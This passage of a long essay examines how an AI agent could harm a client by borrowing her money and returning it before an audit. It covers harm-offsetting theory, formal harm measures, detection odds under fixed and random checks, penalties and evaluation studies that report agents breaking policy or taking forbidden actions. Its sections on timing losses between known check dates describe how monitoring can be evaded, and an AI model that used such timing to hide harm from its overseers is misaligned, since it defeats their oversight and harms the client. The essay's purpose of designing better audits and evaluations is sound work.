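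An obvious explanation is that A does no harm in Zap Offsetting. The philosophers John Broome and William MacAskill have defended carbon offsets in this way. Deigan disagrees, because the red weight is still on the scale when the zap comes and makes it more painful. Unloading a gun before pulling the trigger prevents the trigger pull from doing harm, but removing the blue weight doesn't stop the red one from adding to the pain.

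The usual excuses for harming people don't apply either. A doctor may amputate a patient's leg to save their life, but not to save the other leg if the patient values both equally and hasn't agreed. In Zap Offsetting, A only gets a blue weight instead of a red one, and C gets nothing. C's consent doesn't explain why A may make the swap, since Deigan thinks A could do so even if C objected.

Deigan explains this by the structure of the case. A harm is coming whatever the agent does, and its severity depends on the level of some quantity at a certain time. Before then, the agent raises the quantity and also lowers it by at least as much. In Zap Replacement, by contrast, A's zap is a new harm that comes entirely from A.

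Deigan therefore replaces the usual moral constraint against doing harm with one against increasing harm without offsetting the increase. The conditional version reads: "Don't increase harm if you have not and will not fully offset it." It needs a rule against double counting, because if A adds two 1 lb weights and removes one, the single removal must not excuse both additions. Deigan suggests spreading each reduction over all the increases in proportion to their size. If A adds weights of 1 lb and 2 lb and ties on a balloon that lifts 1 lb, the balloon offsets a third of a pound of the first weight and two thirds of a pound of the second, so A still has 2 lb to offset.

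The holistic version is simpler. An agent's net contribution to a harm must not be positive, judged over the agent's whole pattern of behaviour instead of act by act. Deigan compares this to a broken promise, where the fault lies in the whole pattern, not in making the promise or in any single thing the person did instead of keeping it. In Zap Replacement, A's net contribution to the new pain is positive, although the effect on C's total welfare is zero. The constraint applies to each harm separately, so a benefit elsewhere in C's life can't offset the new pain.

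Compensation doesn't count as offsetting a harm. Deigan puts compensated harm, whether the compensation comes before or after, in the same class as Zap Replacement. Someone might be indifferent between no zap and a zap with $200, but another person who made that exchange for them without asking could still violate their autonomy.

A final revision applies the same idea to the separate aspects of a single harm, such as how intense a pain is and how long it lasts. If one scale set the voltage of the zap and another set its length, Deigan thinks A would not be allowed to move weights between them without C's consent, even if the result was no worse overall. The aspectual version of the constraint forbids a positive net contribution to any aspect of a harm. Suppose Ana is about to be $50 short for 20 days, and an agent arranges for her to be $1,000 short for one day instead. The simple severity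 formula treats the two shortfalls as equal, because both come to 1,000 dollar-days. The aspectual constraint forbids the exchange because Ana ends up short by a larger amount.

Case A doesn't qualify as offsetting. Ana would not have been short of money if the agent hadn't taken it, so the agent caused the whole shortfall. By the 28th, she has already been short for 25 days, and returning the money can't reduce that time.

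A different loan could qualify. Suppose Ana will already be $200 short of her rent on the 15th, and her landlord charges a late fee of 10% of any shortfall that day. The agent takes another $100 on the 5th and puts it back on the 10th. The fee is $20, as it would have been without the loan, so the agent has offset its contribution to the fee. But if Ana needed the $100 on the 7th, going without it is a separate harm that the agent has not offset. Deigan's argument therefore supports checking a single date only when the severity of the harm is determined on that date and nothing before it matters. In this example that date is the 15th, but the audit takes place on the 1st.

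The words "have not and will not" make the conditional constraint hard to apply. Suppose two agents each take $100 on the 5th in identical circumstances. One returns it on the 10th and the other never does. The constraint permits the first taking and forbids the second, but an auditor who looks on the 7th can't tell them apart. The holistic version moves the fault from the taking to the whole pattern, but the auditor still has to wait until the agent's last chance to offset has passed. An agent can avoid this wait by offsetting first, for instance by adding $100 on the 5th and taking it out on the 10th. If the offset comes second, the auditor must also consider the chance that it never comes, as with any promise of later repayment.

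Deigan acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain why it should matter whether A adjusted an existing harm or replaced it with an identical one, if C is no worse off in either case. Deigan considers the idea that constraints on harm protect people's autonomy, but it isn't clear how this would explain the difference. People who judge harm by the net result can fairly say that the distinction rests on intuition. This gap matters less in Ana's case, however, because in Zap Replacement an equal harm was already on its way to C, while Ana faced no harm until the agent acted.

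### What a payment can leave out

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why people shouldn't be allowed to cross the boundaries that rights set around someone's body or property, provided they pay full compensation. He meant enough compensation to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. A net-result rule applies the same standard.

One of Nozick's objections is that a rule requiring only full compensation lets the agent set the price at the lowest amount that leaves the other person no worse off. If interest is all that Ana lost, $8.22 on top of her $1,000 fully compensates her, and the agent keeps the other $31.78 of its $40 profit. If the agent had asked first, she could have bargained for any amount up to the full $40, and splitting the $31.78 evenly would have given her $24.11 in total.

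Another objection is that compensation leaves out people who were afraid but never harmed. People who know that someone may break their arm will be afraid even if they know they would be paid for it, and those who escape injury get nothing for their fear. If an agent manages 1,000 accounts and borrows from one each month, all the clients may worry about their rent, but the agent repays only one. This objection is stronger for assault than for taking small sums of money. Nozick also saw a case for allowing some boundary crossings with compensation when negotiating beforehand would be impossible or too costly. An agent usually can't rely on this exception if it can message Ana before it moves her money.

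Joel Feinberg's cabin case, from *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), shows that paying for a harm and justifying it are separate matters. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks that the blizzard justifies the hiker's actions but that the hiker still owes the owner compensation. The agent in case A can also compensate Ana, but a chance to earn $40 does not justify harming her the way an emergency could.

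In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), Robert Goodin distinguishes compensation that lets people pursue the same ends as before from compensation that helps them pursue other ends instead. If Ana borrows $1,000 to pay her rent on time and the agent later covers the $50 the loan cost her, she has still done what she set out to do. If she missed her sister's wedding because she couldn't buy a train ticket, the agent can only offer her something else, such as a holiday she would enjoy as much. Goodin considers the second kind inferior, even when it leaves the person equally satisfied overall.

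Goodin's distinction is particularly relevant to transient harm because many ends can only be achieved by a certain date. Even if the agent returns every dollar on the 28th, Ana will still have missed the wedding. An auditor who sees the right balance on the 1st can tell that she has the same means as before, but not whether she lost an end that money can no longer buy.

### Formal measures and the date of the outcome

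Researchers have also defined harm mathematically so that an AI system can take it into account. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Let y be the actual outcome, y* the outcome under the default action, and U(y) the value of an outcome to the person affected. The harm is

H = E[max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}],

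where E means the average over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The maximum with zero ensures that cases in which the action helped don't cancel those in which it did damage.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, but the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

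To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximise

V = U − λH,

where λ is the weight that the agent gives to harm. This weight can make a real difference. In a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg a day. The model also showed that a lower dose could reduce harm by 90% at a cost of only 2% of the drug's effect.

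In case A, the weight λ may make no difference. Suppose the default is to leave Ana's account alone, and the outcome is her balance on the next 1st. That balance is $1,000 whether or not the agent borrows the money, so H = max{0, 1,000 − 1,000} = 0, and λH is zero for any λ. This is an inference from the definition; Richens and colleagues don't state it. It holds for any transient harm that doesn't change the outcome, if the system measures the outcome only at the end.

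Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, d, in place of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default can depend on custom. A waiter who gets no tip suffers harm in the United States, where waiters expect one, but perhaps not in Europe. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm compared with a given alternative is

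max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where o is the actual outcome, o′ is the better one, and u gives the utility of each. The total is the largest such amount over all the alternatives that meet the causal condition. Taking the smaller of d and u(o′) prevents a missed windfall from counting as harm. If d is $1,000 and the agent could have raised Ana's balance to $1,200, leaving it at $1,000 does no harm.

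This definition better handles the case of the two agents who are each ready to take Ana's money. When testing whether an action caused an outcome, Beckers and colleagues allow other facts to be held as they actually were, including the fact that the second agent did not take the money. Ana would then have had $1,000 if the first agent had left it alone, so the first agent caused the loss. Richens and colleagues can reach the same result with an extended definition that follows only certain causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom in choosing the paths.

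Case A still scores zero under their definition if the outcome is the balance on the next 1st, since $1,000 is not below a default of $1,000. Again, this is an inference from the definition. Case B would score zero as well if the outcome counted the agent's promise at face value. Nothing in either definition requires a final balance, however. Beckers and colleagues combine everything that matters about the result into a single outcome variable, and they mention that a model can include variables with dates. For case A, the choice of variable determines the harm:

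| What the outcome measures | Value if the agent leaves the money | Value if the agent borrows it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on the next 1st | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Lowest balance during the month | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Dollar-days of shortfall, as a negative number | 0 | −25,000 | 25,000 |

Richens and colleagues also sketch a version that measures harm at every step, for agents that make a series of decisions. Suppose each step is a day, the value of a day is Ana's balance, and a designer subtracts λ times the total harm from the agent's profit. Ignoring discounting, taking the money on the 3rd now counts as $1,000 of harm, and returning it on the 28th does not offset that harm. The plan in case A is worth 40 − 1,000λ dollars to the agent, so any λ above 0.04 makes it unprofitable.

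But each day's comparison starts from the state the agent has already created. On the 4th, the account is empty. If the default action is still to leave it alone, Ana would have nothing under the default either, so that day's harm is zero. The total stays at $1,000 whether the agent keeps the money for one day or 25. To make the length of the loss count, the designer has to specify that the default action is to return any missing money immediately. Each day of delay then adds another $1,000, and the total for case A rises to $25,000.

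## Can checks at intervals catch harm done between them?

Someone has to find out about Ana's 25 days without money before anyone can count them. The monthly checks in case A miss them, but a different schedule might reveal the loss. How well a schedule works depends mainly on how long the loss lasts compared with the gap between checks, and on whether the agent knows the check dates.

### The odds of seeing a short loss

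Suppose an auditor checks Ana's account every p days, and the agent causes a loss that lasts d days. If d is shorter than p, an agent that knows the dates can take the money just after one check and return it before the next, so the auditor never sees the loss. If d is longer than p, at least one check falls during the loss, so the auditor sees it.

Now suppose the auditor still checks every p days but picks the first date at random and keeps it secret. As far as the agent can tell, the next check is equally likely to come at any time in the next p days. The auditor sees the loss if the check comes within the first d of them, so for losses shorter than p

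chance of detection = d/p.

If the agent doesn't know the dates, checks every 30 days have an 83% chance (25/30) of catching the 25-day loss in case A. But an agent that notices one check can count forward 30 days to the next and time the loss to fall between them, which brings the chance back to zero.

Checks at fully random times avoid this problem. Let μ be the average number of checks per day, and suppose that a check is equally likely at every moment, however recently the last one took place. Split the loss into n short pieces, each d/n days long. The chance that no check falls in a given piece is about 1 − μd/n, so the chance that none falls in any of them is about (1 − μd/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−μd), and

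chance of detection = 1 − e^(−μd).

Random checks will probably miss a single short loss, but they are likely to catch an agent that causes such losses repeatedly. With one random check a day on average, the auditor has about an 8% chance of seeing a two-hour loss (d = 1/12). If the agent causes thirty such losses, they last 2.5 days in total, and the auditor has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one.

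| Schedule | Two-hour loss | 25-day loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days, dates known | 0% | 0% |
| Every 30 days, dates secret | 0.3% | 83% |
| Random, one per 30 days on average | 0.3% | 57% |
| Every day, times known | 0% | 100% |
| Random, one a day on average | 8% | Almost 100% |

The drawback of random checks is that they can leave long gaps. With one random check per 30 days on average, 37% of 30-day periods contain no check. If the agent took Ana's money permanently, the auditor would have a 5% chance of not noticing within 90 days, while a fixed monthly check would reveal the loss within 30 days. An auditor can combine the two, using fixed checks to limit how long a loss can go unnoticed and random ones to make short losses risky for the agent.

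To catch a single two-hour loss 95% of the time, the auditor would need about 36 random checks a day. Twelve fixed checks a day, two hours apart, would reveal every loss lasting more than two hours, but an agent that knew the times could still take the money for an hour and 59 minutes undetected.

### The penalty needed to deter it

An auditor who misses most short losses can still deter them with a large enough penalty. Suppose a loss earns the agent a gain g, the auditor sees it with probability P, and the agent then pays a penalty F. The agent expects to earn

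g − P·F,

which is negative if F is greater than g/P. At an 8% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 12.5 times the gain. If the agent could make $40 from a two-hour loan of Ana's money, the penalty would have to be more than $500. It could be 11.5 times the gain if the agent also had to hand over the $40 when the auditor caught it.

This multiple applies when the gain has a fixed size, like the profit on one quick trade. It matters less when the gain grows with time. In case A, the agent earns $40 in 25 days, or $1.60 a day. At that rate, it earns 13 cents in two hours, so a penalty of about $1.67 is enough. Longer loans earn more but are easier to detect. With one random check a day, a flat penalty of slightly more than $40 would make every loan of up to 25 days unprofitable.

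The auditor can also lower the necessary penalty by examining past records. Suppose the agent takes Ana's money for two hours on thirty occasions in a month and gains the same amount from each loan. If the auditor penalises only the loans that a check reveals, the penalty for each must exceed 12.5 times the gain. But if one discovery leads the auditor to go through the bank statements at the end of the month and penalise all thirty loans, the agent has a 92% chance of being penalised for every loan. A penalty of about 1.1 times the gain per loan is then enough.

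All these sums assume that the agent compares expected profits, as the agent in case A did, and that the penalty affects its choices. A fine on the operator doesn't change the agent's behaviour unless the operator makes the agent treat the fine as a cost. An operator with $100 also can't pay a $500 fine. Like a forfeited stake, the penalty compensates Ana only if she receives it.

### A buffer that covers the gap

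Engineers face a similar problem even when no agent is dishonest. A robot's controller usually measures the robot's position at intervals and keeps the same command until the next measurement. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) describes how a robot can briefly leave the safe set between measurements even though it meets the safety condition at each measurement. The risk is greater when the measurements are far apart or the robot moves fast.

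The usual remedy is to keep some distance from the edge. Suppose Ana's welfare margin can't fall by more than L dollars a day, and checks are p days apart. At a time s days after a check at tₖ, where s is at most p, her margin is

h(tₖ + s) ≥ h(tₖ) − L·s ≥ h(tₖ) − L·p.

If Ana's margin is at least L·p at every check, the right-hand side is never negative, so her margin is never negative between checks either. With L = $10 a day and weekly checks, the buffer has to be $70. Ana starts at her baseline, so the agent would first have to put $70 of its own money into her account. Daily checks would cut the buffer to $10 but require seven times as many checks.

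In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) bound how far a machine's safety margin can fall between measurements, for machines in general. If the machine's state can't move faster than a speed Δ, then in a time s it moves at most sΔ from its last measured position. If the safety margin changes by no more than ℓ per unit of distance, the margin can't fall faster than L = ℓΔ. They call the resulting loss of usable space the physical margin, because it amounts to shrinking the safe set.

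A buffer that assumes the worst at all times can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the agent is spending $2 a day of Ana's money at the time of the check, and its spending can't speed up by more than $1 a day each day. In the next seven days, it can spend at most

2 × 7 + ½ × 1 × 7² = $38.50,

so a buffer of $38.50 is enough, compared with $70 if the auditor knows only that spending never exceeds $10 a day. Breeden and colleagues prove that a method of this kind needs at most half the correction for the gap between measurements that one of their simpler methods needs. They also simulated a small vehicle avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft turning to face a new direction. Their methods completed the tasks in cases where an older and more cautious one failed.

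These methods fail for instant harms, such as a bank transfer that takes Ana's balance from $1,000 to zero in a single step. Her margin has no maximum rate of fall, so no value of L works. The proof by Liu and colleagues also depends on a limit on how quickly the rate of change can change, and a sudden jump has no such limit. The only buffer that covers the transfer is the whole amount the agent can take, so Ana would need an extra $1,000 in her account at every check. That comes close to the full security that some people would require before the agent takes anything. When an agent deletes a file, the equivalent buffer is a backup copy that the agent can't reach.

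Another option is to slow the harm down. If the bank lets the agent move no more than $10 a day, Ana's margin can again fall by at most $10 a day, so a $70 buffer covers a week. Delaying transfers also works. If they take two days to go through and the auditor looks at pending transfers every day, the auditor can stop each one before Ana loses any money. Neither method requires more frequent checks, but both make the agent slower at its legitimate work.

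### Why a brief violation may not matter

Some control engineers think that guaranteeing safety between measurements is not always worth the difficulty. In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) require safety only at the moments of measurement. Guarantees for the time in between usually depend on properties of the machine that are hard to estimate, and cautious estimates may make the machine behave very conservatively. Reducing this caution usually requires extremely frequent measurement, which may be impractical and can expose effects that the engineer's model leaves out. Taylor and colleagues add that in practice "inter-sample safety violations at high sample rates can be inconsequential", and may even be undetectable.

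Practical safety is a looser alternative to the strict guarantee. An engineer chooses a small distance R, and the method keeps the machine within R of the safe set at every measurement, as long as measurements are frequent enough. A smaller R may require more frequent measurements.

Checking at intervals makes sense for quantities that change slowly. Suppose Ana's margin can't rise or fall faster than $10 a day and is at least zero at every hourly check. At worst, it falls from zero for half an hour and then rises for half an hour, so she is never more than 21 cents short. Few people would pay for extra checks to prevent a shortfall that small.

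But for transfers, frequent checks don't limit the size of the loss. A minute after one hourly check, an agent can take all of Ana's $1,000, then return it just before the next. If it repeats this all day, her account is empty about 98% of the time. Over 25 days, the loss comes to almost the same number of dollar-days as in case A, even though the auditor has made 600 checks instead of none. The argument for ignoring brief violations depends on their being accidental, as when a robot drifts out of the safe set between measurements. It is much weaker for an agent that plans around the checks.

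### What banks do at the end of the quarter

Banks give some idea of how people respond to checks on known dates. Investors and regulators often judge a bank by its leverage, meaning its assets relative to its capital, but they may see only the figures for the last day of the quarter. A bank can look safer by shrinking its balance sheet for that day and expanding it again afterwards.

Before it collapsed in September 2008, Lehman Brothers made its debts look smaller in its quarterly reports by reducing them for a few days. It used a version of a repo, a deal in which a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back shortly afterwards. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. In the deals Lehman called Repo 105, it handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received and recorded the exchange as a sale. It used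 the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, so its assets and debts both fell. A few days later, it borrowed money to buy the securities back.

Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, described these deals in his 2010 report. They removed about $39 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007 and about $50 billion at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman reported net leverage of 12.1 on the second date, but it would have been 13.9 without the deals. Its balance sheet looked better on the reporting date, just as Ana's account looks full on the 1st. The main difference is that Lehman misled its investors about risk, while the agent in case A deprives Ana of her own money.

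Later rules on leverage allow a rough comparison between reporting on one date and reporting an average. The 2018 *Annual Economic Report* of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, found that euro area banks, which reported quarter-end figures, cut their dollar repo borrowing around reporting dates. The combined year-end cuts by major banks had grown from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion since public reporting of the leverage ratio began in 2015. The swings were smaller for banks from the United States and the United Kingdom, where the rules used daily averages.

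This is what one would expect if banks respond to the choice of date, but the banks in these countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap the averages explain. It does show that well-informed actors will go to considerable expense to look good on one day when that day determines how others judge them. But people run these banks, so it doesn't show that AI agents would respond in the same way.

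Daily averages would expose case A. In a 30-day month, Ana has $1,000 for five days and nothing for 25, so her average balance is $167. But high balances on some days can still offset low ones on others. If the agent put $6,000 in her account for those five days, her average would be exactly $1,000, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. A measure of hard violation would avoid this problem by averaging only her shortfalls, giving an average shortfall of $833 either way.

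### What tests of AI agents have measured

The auditor in case A could find the loan without extra checks by reading Ana's bank statement instead of her balance, since the statement lists a transfer on the 3rd and another on the 28th. Similarly, people who test AI agents can just compare the final state with the correct one, or they can also read the log of what the agent did.

The general argument for logs is that two runs can end in the same state even though one of them involved unsafe steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also point out that a coding agent gets the same score whether it fails because of a small syntax error or because it deleted a whole branch of a project. They argue that better tests wouldn't make logs unnecessary, because test designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might find. They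 accept that the methods for reading logs are imperfect and don't claim that logs are enough on their own.

Tests that examine agents' logs find many violations in tasks counted as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on serving simulated airline and retail customers, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had followed company policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Depending on the model and the type of customer, 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved at least one violation.

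When Cao and colleagues counted those runs as failures, GPT-5's success rate with retail customers fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's rate with airline customers fell from 40% to 9%. They checked all 131 of the tainted airline successes by hand and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. Newer models may do better.

Many of these violations have little to do with hidden losses. Some agents invented flight details or made arithmetic errors in refunds, and others promised customers actions they never took. Log readers also find breaches that hurt nobody. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude models, *Willful Disobedience* found messages that broke the instructions by combining text for the user with a tool command. The figures show that a good final state often hides bad conduct, but they don't measure how often it hides a loss someone suffered in the meantime.

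A judge that has the log may still miss what is in it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a language model as a judge on *Claw-Eval*, their set of 300 agent tasks. They gave it the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the task's grading code. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their full grading system found. It also missed 15 of 118 cases of poor recovery from technical errors, which tend to leave visible error codes in the transcript.

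The judge had seen every tool call, although Ye and colleagues present this as a failure of grading that can't see what the agent did. When they added the server's records, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The full system did better because it ran fixed rules, such as a search for forbidden tool calls, while the language model sometimes produced justifications for the agent's actions. The result is better evidence for using automatic rules than for grading from logs instead of final states.

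Judging errors also lower the odds of detection. If a check overlooks an existing loss 44% of the time by chance, one check at a random time each day finds a two-hour loss about 4.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a check that never overlooks one. An auditor could make up for this with more checks if the errors were independent, but more checks won't catch violations that the judge misses every time.

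Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared the two kinds of evidence more directly. They gave a language model either the record of what an agent had done and said, or tools for inspecting the computer that the agent had used. Both versions gave a verdict on 127 runs in which the agent had really done harm, such as stealing files or payment card details:

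| | Found in the final state | Missed in the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the log | 66 | 10 |
| Missed in the log | 33 | 18 |

The judge that inspected the final state found 78% of the harms, the one that read the log found 60%, and together they found 86%. The 33 harms found only in the final state had left lasting effects, mostly through actions that looked routine in the log. In eight of the ten cases found only in the log, the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but left the computer as it was. An agent that causes a loss and then restores everything also leaves the computer as it was, so those eight runs are a better guide to transient harm than the overall totals, in which the final-state judge did better.

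Some of the harms that both judges missed show the limits of a single inspection. In one run, the effects of a program that secretly records keystrokes hadn't appeared when one judge inspected the computer. In another, the agent had deleted documents, but that judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed because it had no baseline, a record of the computer's original state.

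In this study, a judge given both kinds of evidence was less thorough than one given only the tools, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run compared with 24.1. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend getting two separate verdicts and looking more closely wherever they differ. However, treating either verdict as enough to flag a run raised the number of false alarms from 6 to 15 in 86 harmless runs. The study is also small, and the researchers used one agent model in each setting and didn't repeat the judges' verdicts to see whether they were stable.

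The wording of a record can also influence a judge. Setia and colleagues kept an agent's action and its result the same but changed the instructions around it. The judge that read the log found the harm in 4 of 6 runs when the instructions asked the agent to confirm that it had complied, but in only 1 of 6 when they also described the action as authorised. Six runs are too few to rule out chance. The judge that inspected the final state found the harm every time. The risk that wording will sway a judge is another reason for the bank, not the agent, to keep Ana's record.

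None of these studies isolates harm that an agent did and then undid, and some tests exclude it by design. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) grades 507 business tasks by comparing the final database with the correct one, and counts only lasting changes as side effects. The simulated workplace in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) has no operation for restoring an earlier state. *EvoUndo* (2026) covers ways to reverse changes to an agent's own software, and its final-state checks allow any side effects of the recovery that disappear before verification.

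*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as any unauthorised action that visibly changes the outside world. By that definition, the agent in case A loses control on the 3rd. But the program that scores the study's 1,800 runs looks for a "persistent or consequential effect". A loan that the agent repaid would not have a persistent effect, so the score would depend on whether someone had decided in advance that going without money is consequential.

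In long tasks, software often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. Ying and colleagues tested five models in ten kinds of work where a forbidden action was available and a permitted route to the goal remained open. The agents took the forbidden action in 62% of runs when the summary left out the limits on their actions, and in none when the limits were still there. If a summary dropped the no-worse-off rule on the 2nd, the agent might take Ana's money on the 3rd without any plan to avoid the audit.

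Other scoring rules would probably count a loss even after the agent reversed it. In *Claw-Eval*, a single forbidden tool call can reduce the score for the whole task to zero, and later good work can't raise it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives ambiguous instructions in 45 of its 201 tasks. Any successful change to the data in those 45 counts as a violation, so changing it back would not help the agent. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes the same principle for monitoring agents at work. An action that compensates for an earlier breach meets a separate requirement and "does not erase the earlier deviation". Nobody has yet tested this design, and *Claw-Eval* and *Task Success Is Not Enough* don't report how often agents reversed their actions.

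A direct test would give agents a profitable chance to borrow a client's money and return it before the next check. Some agents would know the dates of the checks, and others would face the same number of checks at random times. A full record from the simulated bank would show how often each group borrowed, including the loans the checks missed. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a few confirmed incidents may be enough when the aim is to find out whether an agent does something dangerous. They would design a search for rare and serious events to miss as few as possible, since a person can easily rule out false alarms afterwards.

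## What is a promise of later repayment worth?

In case B, the auditor sees that Ana's money is gone and must decide what value to record for the agent's promise to repay $1,000 in two years. Ana's welfare margin is zero if the auditor records the promise at face value, and she counts as worse off if the auditor records it at anything less.

### The price of waiting and the price of risk

The promise is worth less than $1,000 today because Ana has to wait and because the agent may never pay. Suppose she discounts money at 5% a year and the agent has a default rate of 20% a year. Both rates are continuous, meaning that they apply at every instant and not just once a year. An amount F due in T years is then worth

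V = F · e^(−(r + λ)T)

today, where r is the discount rate and λ is the default rate. Waiting two years reduces $1,000 to about $905. The chance that the agent hasn't defaulted by then is e^(−0.4), or 67%, which reduces the value further, to about $607. An auditor who used this figure would record a margin of −$393.

The agent would have to promise $1,000 · e^0.5, or about $1,649, for the promise to be worth $1,000 today. This assumes that Ana gets nothing after a default. If she could recover 40% of the debt on the due date, the original promise would be worth about $726.

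A fair price compensates Ana only on average, because she still has a one in three chance of losing her $1,000 permanently. A rule that protects each person from loss should arguably not let the agent take that risk for her.

Asking for a larger repayment can also make default more likely. Suppose the agent has no other money and can safely turn Ana's $1,000 into $1,100 in two years. If it owes her $1,000, it can pay and keep $100. If it owes her $1,649, it can't pay in full and keeps nothing. Suppose it can instead take a gamble with a 30% chance of returning $3,000 and a 70% chance of losing everything. The gamble returns only $900 on average, but the agent keeps $1,351 if it wins. Its expected gain is $405, while Ana's expected repayment is $495, compared with $1,100 from the safe investment. The true chance of default is then 70%, so even $1,649 is too little to compensate her for the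 risk. An agent that can't safely earn $649 with Ana's money can't make her a fair promise.

### Whose rate should count

Many learning agents have their own discount factor. If an agent multiplies future costs by 0.99 for each day of delay, a $1,000 payment due in two years counts as a cost of 0.99^730 × $1,000, or about $0.65, today. A $1,649 payment counts as about $1.07. Such an agent would promise to pay up to $1.5 million in two years in exchange for $1,000 today. On the due date, however, the payment counts at its full amount, so a generous promise doesn't show that the agent will pay.

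The auditor should use Ana's discount rate because she is the one who waits. The promise is worth about $534 to her if she could have lent her money at 12% a year, but only $368 if she has to borrow at 30% to pay her bills. An auditor who applied one market rate to every client would overvalue promises to the clients who are shortest of money. Someone independent of the operator should estimate the default rate, because the operator benefits if that rate looks low.

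The choice of rate also affects harms that arrive late. Suppose the agent signs Ana up for a $1,000 charge due in two years. The default rate doesn't reduce this loss, because she must pay no matter what happens to the agent.

| Discount rate | Value of a $1,000 promise | Size of a $1,000 charge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year, continuous | $607 | $905 |
| 12% a year, compounded yearly | $534 | $797 |
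| 30% a year, continuous | $368 | $549 |
| Factor of 0.99 a day | $0.44 | $0.65 |

An agent that could choose its own discount rates would use a low one for its promises, to make them look valuable, and a high one for the harm it postpones, to make that harm look small. Someone else should therefore set a single rate in advance and apply it to both.

### Discounting money and discounting welfare

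Many philosophers accept a discount rate for money but reject one for welfare, because only money can be invested for a return. If Ana invests $905 today at 5%, she will have about $1,000 in two years, but she can't invest an hour without pain and get a longer one later.

Economists separate the two in the Ramsey formula:

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the rate at which welfare itself is discounted over time, g is the yearly growth in what a person can spend, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the person gets richer. If δ is zero, η is 1 and spending grows by 2% a year, the discount rate on money is still 2%. If Ana instead expects her spending to fall by 2% a year, the rate is −2%, and a dollar in two years is worth more to her than a dollar now.

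The ethical dispute is about δ. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against giving effects less weight merely because they are further in the future. Distant effects are often less certain, and the people they reach may be richer, but Parfit thought that each of these considerations should count separately and only where it applies, rather than as a fixed reduction for every year of delay. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert.

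Climate economics raises similar worries. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* observes that expressing every effect as discounted consumption simplifies hard questions about what happens to people and how much it matters morally.

Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* defends discounting future welfare. Mogensen accepts that most moral philosophers think δ, the discount rate on future welfare, should be zero, but suggests that they have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on a person's own relationship to those affected. A parent's reason to put their own child first is an example. People may have similar reasons to give more weight to those closer to them in time. One of Parfit's objections was that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms. For instance, a parent may feed their own child before a stranger's, but may not injure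 the stranger's child to do it.

This defence doesn't help the agent in case B, whatever its merits for policy across generations. Ana will be the same person in two years, and the agent's relationship with her will be no less close than it is now.

Another defence relies on risk. According to *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, it is rational to discount future welfare to allow for the chance of outcomes that the decision-maker's model leaves out. For example, an unforeseen event might stop a planned benefit from reaching anyone. In Ana's case, an auditor can include such risks in the probability that she receives the money and still give full weight to her welfare if she does.

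The distinction matters when the agent causes harm that isn't financial. An hour of pain two years from now would count as 54 minutes at a continuous discount rate of 5% a year, but as just over two seconds at the agent's discount factor of 0.99 a day.

### Limits that weaken with time

Discounting can also weaken the constraint on the agent. The constrained decision processes described earlier limit the total discounted cost of a run to a budget d. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1, a single cost at step t can be as large as 1/0.99^t:

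| Step at which the cost falls | Largest cost allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 152 |
| 1,000 | About 23,000 |

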